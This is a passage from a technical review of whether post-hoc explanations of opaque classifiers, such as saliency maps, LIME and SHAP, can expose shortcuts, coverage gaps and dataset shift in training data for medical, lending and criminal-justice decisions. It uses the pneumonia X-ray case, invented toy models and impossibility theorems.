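# Explaining opaque classifiers to catch unrepresentative training data in high-stakes decisions

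## The problem, the kinds of unrepresentative data and the kinds of explanation

A classifier is a computer model that sorts cases into categories, or scores them so that someone else can sort them. Hospitals use classifiers to flag suspicious scans, lenders to grade applicants, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Developers rarely write the sorting rule by hand. Instead, a program derives it from training data, which are past cases whose answers are already known. The rule suits new people only to the extent that they resemble those past cases. If they differ too much, a classifier can look accurate in testing but make mistakes in use. One proposed remedy is to explain the classifier's decisions by showing which features drive its output, so that a doctor, an auditor or the person judged may notice that the training data were unrepresentative before the classifier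 does harm.

In a well-known study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals at Indiana University. They trained a neural network to detect pneumonia using some of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It reached an AUC of 0.931 on other images from those two sources, but only 0.815 on the Indiana images. (The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one; guessing gives 0.5.)

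Much of the difference seems to arise because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. A model could therefore do well without using any information about the lungs, by ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. Zech and colleagues found that this ranking gives an AUC of 0.861. About 91% of the pneumonia images in the pooled data come from Mount Sinai, against 20% of the images without pneumonia, so the expected AUC is ½ + (0.91 − 0.20)/2, or roughly 0.86. On each hospital's images separately, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, the trained network scored 0.805 and 0.733.

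The same team trained a second model to name the hospital, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Heatmaps of that model highlighted a small metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) says that the pneumonia model itself had learned to detect the token. That goes a little further than the evidence, since the heatmaps came from the model that named hospitals. Cropping out the corner would still have left enough information to identify the hospital. When the original team divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 of them on average were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

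The best evidence that the pneumonia model relied on which hospital an image came from is an experiment in which Zech and colleagues varied the training data. They drew new sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%, and changed only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. With equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on held-back images from the training hospitals and 0.732 at Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, its score rose to 0.899 on the held-back images but fell to 0.641 at Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because that set held only 39 pneumonia images.

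### Opaque classifiers and high-stakes decisions

Nobody could have found this flaw by reading the model. The network had 6,963,081 adjustable numbers, and no single one stands for "lung" or "token". *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) calls a model a black box if its function is too complicated for any human to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. From here on, an opaque classifier is a model that people cannot follow for either reason.

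A classifier can be opaque because it is secret or because it is complex, and these problems need different remedies. The owner of a secret model can end the secrecy by publishing it, but if the model consists of seven million numbers, publishing them barely helps a reader understand it. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict re-arrest, is secret, but that doesn't mean the task needs a complicated model. Rudin reports that three short rules about age and past crimes predict re-arrest as well as COMPAS does.

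A decision is high-stakes when it deeply affects someone's life and is hard to undo, such as a decision about bail, parole, a diagnosis, a loan or a place on a police list. High stakes rule out the easiest way to find a flaw in a classifier, which is to use it and wait for errors to show up. A shop can learn from its sales that it recommends the wrong shoes, but a hospital that misses pneumonia may find out only after patients are harmed, or not at all.

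### What "unrepresentative" means

Write x for everything the classifier receives about a case and y for the correct answer. P_train(x, y) is then the distribution of cases and answers in the training data, and P_use(x, y) the distribution among the people whom the classifier will judge. Training data are unrepresentative when

P_train(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y)

in ways that affect the decision. The same inequality, with a test set in the place of real use, appears in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (2022). The rider about the decision is needed because any two collections of data differ somewhere. A change in the file names of the X-rays is harmless if the classifier never receives the file names.

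Statisticians have used "representative" more loosely. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, found no generally accepted definition and contrast two common ones. Under the first, a representative sample is a miniature of the population, with every group in its true proportion. Under the second, it covers the population, with enough cases from every group whatever the proportions. These can conflict. If a group makes up 1% of a country, a miniature of 10,000 people contains 100 of its members, which may be far too few for a model to learn how they differ, so covering the group means sampling more than its share. *Predictive Representativity* (2025) adds that, under either definition, even a sample that matches its own population perfectly guarantees nothing about how a model performs in another one. This is why the comparison above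 is with P_use, the people the classifier will be used on.

The inequality can hold for different reasons, and an explanation may be able to reveal one but not another.

A coverage gap is a group of people who are missing from the training data or too rare in it for the model to learn how they differ. Skin cancer is the usual example. Most models rely on large public image archives that contain few pictures of dark skin, as *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions* notes. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis, reports a pooled AUC 0.07 lower for darker skin than for lighter skin. This difference does not prove that missing data is the cause, since some lesions may be harder to photograph. But a coverage gap can also affect white patients, depending on where the classifier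 is used. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* describes an algorithm that had learned mainly from East Asian skin and performed badly on white Americans.

A shortcut, also called a spurious correlation, is a feature that predicts the label in the training data only because of how the data were collected. The hospital's token is one. Early models for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays could use many others, because their makers often took all the positive images from one source and all the negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a dataset of this type, with 408 positive X-rays, gathered largely from figures in scientific articles, and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources, even the arrows that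 authors draw on published figures, then predicts the disease perfectly. Several teams took their negative cases from a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five, as *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* points out. Their COVID patients were adults, so a network could score well on such data by telling children from adults.

Data that matched at the start can also stop matching. Dataset shift is the general name for a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the cases met in use, so in the strict sense it includes everything above; people mostly invoke it for changes over time or between sites. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026), in *dashi*, a description of software for detecting such changes, divide it by the part of P(x, y) that moves:

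| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x), the mix of cases | P(y given x), what a given case implies | A clinic begins to serve older patients |
| Prior shift | P(y), how common the outcome is | P(x given y), what each outcome looks like | Influenza rises in winter |
| Concept shift | P(y given x), what a given case implies | P(x), the mix of cases | A new treatment changes how a disease progresses |

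Real cases mix these kinds of unrepresentative data. When a pneumonia model is moved to Indiana, both the mix of patients and the share who are ill change. But the shortcut fails because the link between the tag and pneumonia changes. In the training data, an image with the Mount Sinai look had a one-in-three chance of showing pneumonia, and the same look would not imply that chance elsewhere.

A badly chosen or badly measured label is often treated as a kind of unrepresentative data, but it is a different fault. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* lists errors in the labels alongside demographic imbalance and shift between sites. In the pneumonia data, the software that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted an X-ray as positive whenever the radiologist's report raised pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two collections used. The problem is starker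 in criminal justice, where a model of reoffending usually learns from arrests, which depend on where the police look as well as on who commits crimes. Better sampling would not fix this, because the fault is in what the label y records, and even a sample that matched the population in every respect would still record arrests rather than crimes.

### Why a held-out test hides the flaw

Developers normally check a classifier by splitting their data at random, training on one part and testing on the rest. This catches a model that has merely memorised its examples, but it doesn't protect against unrepresentative data, because both parts have the same distribution, P_train. The test therefore estimates the average error over P_train, not the average error over P_use, which is what matters. If every Mount Sinai image carries a Mount Sinai token, the Mount Sinai images in the test set carry it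 too, so a classifier that relies on the token as a shortcut still scores well.

In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore classify the images by at least three rules, using shape (the intended rule), the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or position. All three rules would also pass a test set built the same way, so such a test cannot show which one the network learned. The network had learned to use position, and when the experimenters moved the shapes, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing.

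Average error can hide a coverage gap. Suppose a classifier has a 5% error rate for most patients but a 40% error rate for a group that makes up 1% of the data. The overall test error will be 5.35%, which looks fine, but in a clinic where the group makes up a fifth of the patients, the error will be 12%. Collecting more data in the same way would only make the estimate of this misleading average more precise.

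Two obvious ways to do better are external validation and subgroup testing. External validation means testing the model on labelled cases from a place, time or population that did not supply its training data, as the Indiana images did for pneumonia. Subgroup testing means measuring the error rate separately for each group of people. Both can fail. Subgroup testing requires someone to have recorded the group, and according to *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* only 2.1% of the images in the skin datasets reviewed were labelled with skin type. External validation did catch a problem when DeGrave and colleagues found that their COVID models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from elsewhere. But they also found that some likely shortcuts, such as the patient's sex and position in the picture, were recognisable in both collections. If men are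 more often positive in both places, a model that detects sex will pass an external test too. Even well-designed accuracy tests only measure whether the model's answers are right on the cases tried, while an explanation is supposed to show how the model reached them.

### The kinds of explanation

Most explanations of opaque classifiers are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after training. They fall into several families that differ in what they show the reader.

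Feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one output. A lender's model might score an applicant at 0.3, with income adding 0.1 and a missed payment subtracting 0.2. Researchers disagree about how to calculate these numbers. For images, the method colours each region by its contribution to produce a saliency map. The saliency maps in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* highlighted areas of the lungs, but also wires, tubes and writing on the film.

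A saliency map marks a place, but the viewer has to work out what about that place matters. Concept-based explanations are meant to address this by measuring how much an output depends on a concept that people can name, such as "striped". Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, gives the example of a necktie. In a collection of celebrity photographs, neckties correlate strongly with gender, and networks trained on it consistently classified people in neckties as not smiling. The method requires someone to think of the concept, or to recognise it when a program proposes it.

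Training-point ranking lists the training examples, rather than the parts of the input, that most influenced one output. If the model predicts pneumonia in an Indiana patient, the ranking might return only X-rays from Mount Sinai, and an attentive reader might wonder why. A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have had to differ for the decision to change, for example that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been slightly higher. Stefanowski notes that many counterfactuals may fit a single decision and that even similar methods can return quite different ones.

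An explanation of any of these kinds is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computes, whether or not the model is right. A faithful explanation of the token-reading network would point to the token, which is what someone looking for bad data wants to find. A sensible-looking explanation is evidence of a sensible model only if there is some independent reason to think the explanation is faithful.

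The alternative is an interpretable model, whose calculation people can read and check. The three rules about age and past crimes are an example. Because people read the model itself, they don't need a separate explanation that might be unfaithful to it.

### The proposal as five conditions

Put together, the proposal is that explaining an opaque classifier will lead someone to discover that its training data were unrepresentative, in time to do something about it. For that to happen, all of the following must hold:

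1. The flaw in the data changes what the classifier computes.
2. The explanation shows the change on the cases that someone inspects.
3. The reviewer notices it.
4. The reviewer recognises it as wrong.
5. Someone is able to act on the discovery before the harm occurs.

Every condition must hold for a method to succeed, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. If each of the five steps succeeded four times in five, the method would succeed about one time in three. A method can do fairly well at each step and still miss most flaws, and success at one step is only weak evidence of success at the others.

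These steps can fail in ordinary ways. Noticing is hard even for experts who are looking. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department and the wards used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed. A network could tell the two departments apart every time, yet Zech and colleagues saw the difference only when they went through the images by hand. Recognition is a separate problem, which they also illustrate. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by putting a tube in the chest, so the tube and the diagnosis go together in hospital data. A model might learn to find the tube. Its saliency map would then highlight the chest, roughly where a doctor would expect, and the model would miss the untreated patients who need it most. A coverage gap causes difficulty at an earlier step, because the data lack something and it is not obvious what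 an explanation should show when the model never learned a feature at all.

Explanations can also help the person judged contest the result. People often confuse this use with catching unrepresentative data, but an explanation can serve one purpose without the other. Rudin points out that the COMPAS score depends on more than 130 entries, and that if clerks mistyped only 1% of them, more than half of all forms would contain an error. A defendant who learned which entries counted might find the error and have it corrected, even though the training data were not at fault. It is at least as likely that the data lack people like the applicant and that her explanation does little to help her discover this. She sees an explanation of only one decision, and would need to know about thousands of other records.

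DeGrave and colleagues go furthest, concluding that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using machine-learning models in the clinic. Stefanowski claims only that explanations may reveal biases in a dataset, and he complains that the field invents new methods faster than it tests them. He cites a review in which 97% of the papers described their explanations as serving users, but most had not tested them on any. Zech and colleagues used heatmaps to find the metal token but call the available methods inexact. Rudin, the best-known opponent of explaining opaque models, argues that an explanation that departs from the model at all cannot be relied on when the stakes are high, and that developers should build interpretable models from the start.

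## What feature attributions can and cannot show in principle

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed explanations partly as a way to catch bad training data. In one of their motivating cases, a patient's ID number happened to predict the outcome. They argue that this would be very hard to spot from the raw data and the predictions, but much easier if an explanation listed the ID number among the reasons for a prediction. They also explained a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christian and atheist ones with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which have nothing to do with either belief. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

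Both flaws are shortcuts, and each relies on a feature that a reader can recognise by name. Whether attributions would also expose other kinds of flaw depends on what the attribution scores measure.

### How LIME and Shapley values work

The method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), fits a simple model to the opaque one in the neighbourhood of a single case. For an X-ray, it works like this:

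1. Divide the image into patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many altered copies of the image, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record its score.
4. Give each copy a weight, π = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance.
5. Fit a linear model g that uses at most K patches, choosing its coefficients to make the sum of π·(f − g)² over all the copies as small as possible, where f is the classifier's score.

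The coefficients of g are the attributions. A large positive coefficient means that greying out that patch tends to lower the score.

Someone has to choose the patches, σ and K, and the copies are random, so two runs of LIME on the same image can differ. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) finds sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations that users should not overlook. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that patches can't express every reason. If a model calls sepia-toned photographs "retro", no patch accounts for the label, because the tone covers the whole image. The reversed black and white of Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays would be a shortcut of this kind. Ribeiro and colleagues add that a linear fit may mislead if the model is strongly nonlinear even near the case being explained.

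Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide the gains of a joint venture among the partners. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to classifiers under the name SHAP. The calculation starts from a base value, the model's average score over some reference set. It then adds the facts about the case one feature at a time and records how much the expected score moves as each one arrives. Because the result can depend on the order, the method averages over every possible order. For feature i this gives

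φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where F is the set of all features, the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out i, and v(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Suppose a model gives a score of 1 to patients with both a fever and a cough and 0 to everyone else, and the base value is 0. If the fever comes first, it adds nothing and the cough adds 1. If the cough comes first, it is the other way round. Each therefore gets 0.5.

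Shapley values are additive, meaning that the base value plus all the attributions equals the score. Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions together. The attributions must be additive, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are. Lundberg and Lee also show that LIME's linear fit produces Shapley values if the copies have one particular set of weights.

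This uniqueness holds only after someone has decided what v(S) means and what to compare the case with. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

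For a linear model, if the features are independent, the Shapley formula shrinks to something that fits on one line:

φ_i = w_i · (x_i − b_i)

Here w_i is the model's weight on feature i, x_i is the feature's value in this case, and b_i is its baseline, the feature's average value in the reference set.

### A shortcut: what the reader sees depends on the case and the baseline

The following example is invented. A classifier scores chest X-rays by

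score = 0.2·lesion + 0.7·tag

where each feature is 1 if present in the image and 0 if absent. The tag is a hospital's marker and has nothing to do with disease. Take a baseline of 0 for both features. An image with a lesion and a tag scores 0.9, of which the lesion gets 0.2 and the tag 0.7. The tag stands out, and a radiologist who sees this explanation has a good chance of asking what is going on.

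An image with a lesion but no tag scores 0.2. The lesion again gets 0.2 and the tag gets 0. If the radiologist looks only at images like this one, the model appears to rely on the lesion alone. Now suppose half of the reference images carry the tag, so that its baseline is 0.5. The same untagged image gives the tag an attribution of 0.7 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.35. The possibilities for the tag are:

| Share of reference images with the tag | Attribution in a tagged image | Attribution in an untagged image |
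|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0 |
| Half | 0.35 | −0.35 |
| All | 0 | −0.7 |

The bottom row shows the worrying case, in which a hospital tags all its X-rays and explains them against a reference set of its own X-rays. The tag then gets an attribution of 0 in every image that anyone inspects, although it still adds 0.7 to every score. All six numbers in the table are faithful, but they measure different things because they compare the image with different reference sets.

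For the untagged image, LIME would miss the tag's importance for another reason. It can only grey out patches that are already there, so it never tests the effect of adding a tag.

To find this shortcut, an audit therefore needs some variety, either in the cases it explains or in the reference set. A few dozen images from a hospital that doesn't use the tag would be enough. Those images would not need diagnoses, which is an advantage over external validation because labels are often the main expense.

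### A coverage gap: a faithful explanation with nothing wrong in it

Another invented example shows a harder problem. Let x be a blood measurement, and suppose the true risk of some disease, in per cent, is 2x in group A and x in group B. Group A supplies 95% of the training data, and x has the same spread in both groups. The model doesn't receive the group as an input. The developer fits a straight line through the origin by least squares, and with plenty of data its slope is

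Σxy / Σx² = 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 1 = 1.95

A patient with x = 10 gets a score of 19.5 in either group, and with a baseline of 0, the attribution to x is also 19.5 in both. The true risk is 20 in group A and 10 in group B, so the score is half a point too low for group A and almost double the true risk for group B.

The explanation is perfectly faithful, since the model does multiply x by 1.95. A different baseline would not distinguish the two patients: if it were x = 4, both would get an attribution of 1.95 × 6 = 11.7. A different attribution method would not help either. The patients differ only in their true risk, so any method that works from the model, the reference data and the patient's inputs receives the same information for both and must produce the same explanation, apart from random variation.

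Labelled cases from group B do reveal the problem. Among 100 patients from group B with x = 10, the model predicts 19 or 20 cases of the disease, but only about 10 will have it. If the model were right, the count would typically vary by about 4 by chance, so a shortfall of 9 or 10 would be fairly strong evidence against it, even in this small sample.

A doctor who already knew that x matters half as much in group B might object to the attribution. In this example she could object just as easily to the score, because the two numbers are the same. With twenty inputs, the attributions would help her find the one the model weighted wrongly, but she would still need to know about the group difference beforehand. A reader can notice a shortcut because the model uses an odd feature, whereas this model uses one sensible feature with a sensible sign.

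### Features that help the model without predicting the outcome

Attributions can also raise an alarm about a feature that has no connection with the outcome at all. Let y be 1 for patients who are ill and −1 for those who are healthy, and let the model receive two measurements:

x1 = y + n
x2 = n

where n is noise that is independent of y. One might imagine x1 as the brightness of the lung in an X-ray and x2 as the brightness of the empty margin, with both rising when the exposure is longer. The margin on its own is useless for diagnosis. But x1 − x2 = y, so a model that subtracts the margin is right every time. Statisticians call x2 a suppressor variable, because it removes noise from another feature.

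For an ill patient with n = 3, the measurements are 4 and 3, and the score is 1. With a baseline of 0, the attributions are 4 for the lung and −3 for the margin. A reader could easily conclude that a bright margin is evidence of health, decide that the model has learned a shortcut, and have the margin removed. That would leave y + n, a much worse predictor.

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues analyzed a more general version, with normally distributed noise that the two features only partly share. They found that LIME, SHAP, plain gradients, integrated gradients (which add up the model's slopes along a path from the baseline to the case) and counterfactual explanations all involve the suppressor. Looking only at the top-ranked features doesn't solve the problem, because the best model can put more than twice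 as much weight on the suppressor as on the informative feature. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reports experiments that agree.

Some methods do give the suppressor an attribution of exactly zero. They use the correlations in the training data as well as the model, and one of them measures how much each feature covaries with the model's output.

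Wilming and colleagues think the zero is the better answer, because they count a feature as important only if it has a statistical association with the outcome. But the model does use the margin, and that dependence may matter to someone worried about unrepresentative data. Suppose another hospital's equipment gives the margin its own independent noise, m. The model's output there is y + n − m. If m varies as much as n, this output has twice the noise variance of x1 alone, so subtracting the margin, which helped at the original hospital, makes the output less accurate at the new one.

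The attribution correctly shows that the classifier depends on the feature, but it can't show whether that dependence is a shortcut. Wilming and colleagues make the same point about watermarks, noting that explanation methods do not distinguish a feature that is spuriously associated with the outcome from one that only cancels noise. A reviewer can often tell them apart by checking whether the feature correlates with the label in the training data. The hospital token in the pneumonia images did, but the margin in this example does not.

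### Correlated features and proxies

There are two common ways to define v(S) when features are dependent, a case the examples so far have not covered. The marginal version fills in the unknown features with values from random reference cases, regardless of the known features' values. The conditional version uses only values that occur alongside the known ones. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional version but often approximate it with the marginal one, which is easier to calculate.

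For example, suppose that score = 0.7·tag, that half of the images have the tag, and that the tagged images are exactly those from portable scanners. The model also receives the type of scanner but ignores it. The base value is 0.35 and a tagged image scores 0.7, so the attributions for a tagged image sum to 0.35. The marginal version attributes all 0.35 to the tag. The conditional version attributes 0.175 to the tag and 0.175 to the scanner type, because knowing either one is enough to determine the score.

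The conditional version has credited a feature that the model never uses. The marginal version runs the model on tagged images from fixed scanners. No such images exist, so the model's behaviour on them may be arbitrary. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) show in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that if two inputs are always equal in real data, changing the model only on impossible combinations can alter its marginal SHAP values without changing any real prediction. It's not obvious which version is better for someone looking for bad data. Credit for "portable scanner" is, strictly speaking, unfaithful to the model, but it might be the clue that a reviewer recognises.

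Correlation can also hide a shortcut by splitting its attribution among many features. Suppose ten faint marks that always appear together replace the tag, each adding 0.07 to the score. With a baseline of 0, each mark gets 0.07, so the lesion ranks first with 0.2 even though the marks together contribute 0.7. Something like this may happen in real X-rays, since Zech and colleagues found dozens of regions that were each enough to identify the hospital. Because Shapley values are additive, a reviewer can sum the ten values to recover the 0.7, but only after working out which features belong together.

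Feature attributions also cannot show on their own whether one feature is a proxy for another. A lender may leave race out of its model but include the applicant's postcode, which carries much of the same information. The attribution will credit the postcode, but whether the postcode stands in for race depends on who lives where, not on the model. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue more generally that an auditor cannot use post-hoc explanations to certify that a model reasons fairly without also making assumptions about what causes what.

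### Equally accurate models with different attributions

When features are strongly correlated, the training data may not determine which of them the model will use. Suppose every training image with a lesion also has a tag, and no other image does. Then "score = lesion", "score = tag" and "score = half of each" make identical predictions on every training image and every held-back image from the same source. For an image with both features and a baseline of 0, the attributions to lesion and tag are 1 and 0 under the first formula, 0 and 1 under the second, and 0.5 each under the third. Which model the training produces may depend on its random starting values.

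*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a computer-checked proof, states this as a theorem. When features are correlated and equally good models rank them differently, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose one model ranks the lesion above the tag and an equally accurate one ranks the tag above the lesion. A faithful ranking must match each model, a stable one must be the same for both, and a complete one must place one feature above the other. The mildest remedy is to give up completeness and report that the data cannot separate the two features.

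An explanation describes one trained model, but the flaw is in the data. An auditor might inspect a model that happens to use the lesion, find nothing wrong, and approve a dataset that could just as easily produce a model that relies on the tag when the developer retrains. A possible remedy is to train several models on the same data and compare their attributions. If the models are equally accurate but their attributions for the tag differ, the data may be flawed.

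### The impossibility theorems

The problems above arise from particular arrangements of features. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2024, prove something much more general about methods with two properties:

- A method is complete if the attributions add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], the difference between this case's score and the average score over the baseline.
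- A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution that it would get on its own.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The question is whether a reader can use the attributions to infer how the model behaves near a case, such as whether its score would change if a watermark's pixels changed.

A credit model with income as its only feature shows why it is difficult to infer the effect of a small change in a feature from its attribution. Suppose we explain the score of an applicant who earns £50,000 using an applicant who earns £20,000 as the baseline. Completeness requires income's attribution to equal the difference between their scores. If the score rises from 0.4 to 0.7 between £20,000 and £40,000 and is flat after that, the attribution is +0.3, even though earning £5,000 more or less would not change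 the applicant's score. Now suppose the score dips after £20,000 and then rises steeply, returning to its starting value at £50,000. A small raise would then increase the score substantially, even though income's attribution is 0.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, some model in the class of possible models has any given combination of local behaviour and attribution. First, the feature can vary continuously around the case, and part of the baseline lies outside the range the reader is asking about. Second, the class is rich enough to join any local behaviour in question to straight-line pieces elsewhere, which neural networks of reasonable size can do.

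It follows that any rule for reading the attributions satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity here is the chance of flagging a model that depends on the watermark, and specificity is the chance of clearing one that doesn't, each measured on the worst-case model in the class. If a reader is guaranteed to flag a model that depends on the watermark at least 90% of the time, they can't also be guaranteed to clear a model that doesn't more than 10% of the time. Flagging 90% of models at random, without looking at the attributions, would do equally well. The theorem also undermines the common inference that a feature has no effect if its attribution is near zero. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival.

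One objection is that this is a worst case and that training may rarely produce such awkward models. Two results in the same paper weaken this objection but don't remove it. First, for simple curves of the form a·xⁿ − x, with a random value of a and a suitable baseline, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope at x = 1 at least a quarter of the time. Second, in experiments on eight standard datasets, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case, although gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular data. However, the experiments tested small changes in a feature and, for images, treated each pixel as a separate feature. Whether a whole tag matters is a coarser question and may be easier to answer.

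The theorems leave several ways out. If the model is linear, the attributions do recover its behaviour, which is why the tag example worked at all. If the question concerns a tiny enough change, the gradient answers it. And anyone who can run the model as often as they like can put the question to it directly, by changing the feature and watching the score. If there is a known limit L on how fast the score can change, and a real dependence would move it by at least ε somewhere within a distance δ, then n random trials find the dependence with probability

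1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five trials give 92% for one feature. The number grows exponentially with the number of features that have to change together, and for a watermark of ten pixels Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000.

In the tag example, two runs of the model are enough to show that the tag affects the score, which is 0.9 with the tag and 0.2 without it. But someone must first suspect the tag and have permission to run the model, which the owner of a secret model may refuse. This suggests a modest role for attributions, as a source of suspicions to test directly.

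### When an explanation carries information

Günther and colleagues ask a broader question that also covers counterfactual explanations. Start with the set of all the models that the reviewer considers possible. Learning the score for one case rules out the models that would have given a different score, and learning the explanation rules out some more. They call the explanation informative if the set that remains is strictly less complex than it was before the explanation. Their measure of complexity is the Rademacher complexity,

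R_n = E[ max over f of (1/n) Σ σ_i f(x_i) ]

where x_1 to x_n are random cases and each σ_i is +1 or −1 by the toss of a coin. It measures how well the best model in the set can match purely random labels. If the remaining models can match random labels on other people as well as before, the explanation has not helped the reviewer to learn how the model treats anyone else.

Their main results are as follows.

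| Explanation of one case | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | A function whose slope is limited and changes slowly |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Counterfactual: some case with a different decision | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree of limited depth |
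| Counterfactual: the nearest case with a different decision | (no such result) | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

The nearest counterfactual is so informative because it covers a whole region, guaranteeing that nobody closer to the applicant gets a different decision. Practical programs search for a nearby counterfactual without proving that it is the nearest, so the weaker row applies to them. A developer could also add a certificate to an explanation showing that it changes only slowly around the case. Günther and colleagues prove that this makes gradients informative for any differentiable model whose slope has a known bound.

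The SHAP result holds even for sums of one-feature functions, where SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly. Suppose SHAP correctly shows that being 41 adds 0.3 to an applicant's score. If the function for age can be a tree of any depth, it could jump at 42, so a reviewer can't use the 0.3 to predict the score of an applicant who is 42.

These results assume explanations are calculated exactly and nobody is cheating, so practical difficulties could only make matters worse. Günther and colleagues say the negative results extend to any number of explanations, and leave the positive results for many explanations to future work.

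Some explanations of real models may still be useful. "Any tree of any depth" is a very loose description of what a bank trains, and a reviewer who knew more about the model could learn more from the same explanation. But reviewers usually don't know how smooth an opaque model is, and Günther and colleagues do not say how smooth it would need to be. Their definition is also easy to satisfy, because any reduction in complexity counts, however small.

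A reviewer looking for unrepresentative data explains a few dozen cases to learn about thousands of others, and so needs the kind of information this definition measures. When the reader is the applicant, it may be fair to expect a local explanation to account for only one decision.

Even an explanation that reveals the whole model can leave a coverage gap hidden. In the blood-test example, anyone who knows that the model is a straight line through the origin can work out the rest from a single attribution, since 19.5 at x = 10 means a slope of 1.95. Keeping a model simple, or using an interpretable one from the start, avoids the limits in both sets of theorems, but someone would still need labelled cases from group B to find out that 1.95 is the wrong slope for that group.

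## Tests on models with a deliberately planted flaw

The theorems describe what can go wrong, but not how often explanations fail in practice. The failure rate is hard to measure on a real model because nobody has a complete list of the features it relies on. If a saliency map highlights only the lungs, the model may be sound, or the map may have missed a hospital's token that the model relies on. Researchers therefore plant the flaw themselves. They add a mark to the training images of one class, train a model, confirm that the mark changes its answers, and check whether an explanation shows the mark.

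Researchers who plant a flaw ensure that it changes what the classifier computes, so they can test whether the explanation shows the change. The main experiments use planted shortcuts, so they provide little direct evidence about coverage gaps.

### Looking for a known or an unknown signal

Early results were encouraging. For *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), researchers pasted every bird in a training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. They compared the model's attribution maps with the map they would expect if the model relied on the background. The similarity scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.98 by the more lenient of two standards, where 1 means identical. But the researchers already knew that the background was the flaw, and an auditor usually doesn't know what the flaw is.

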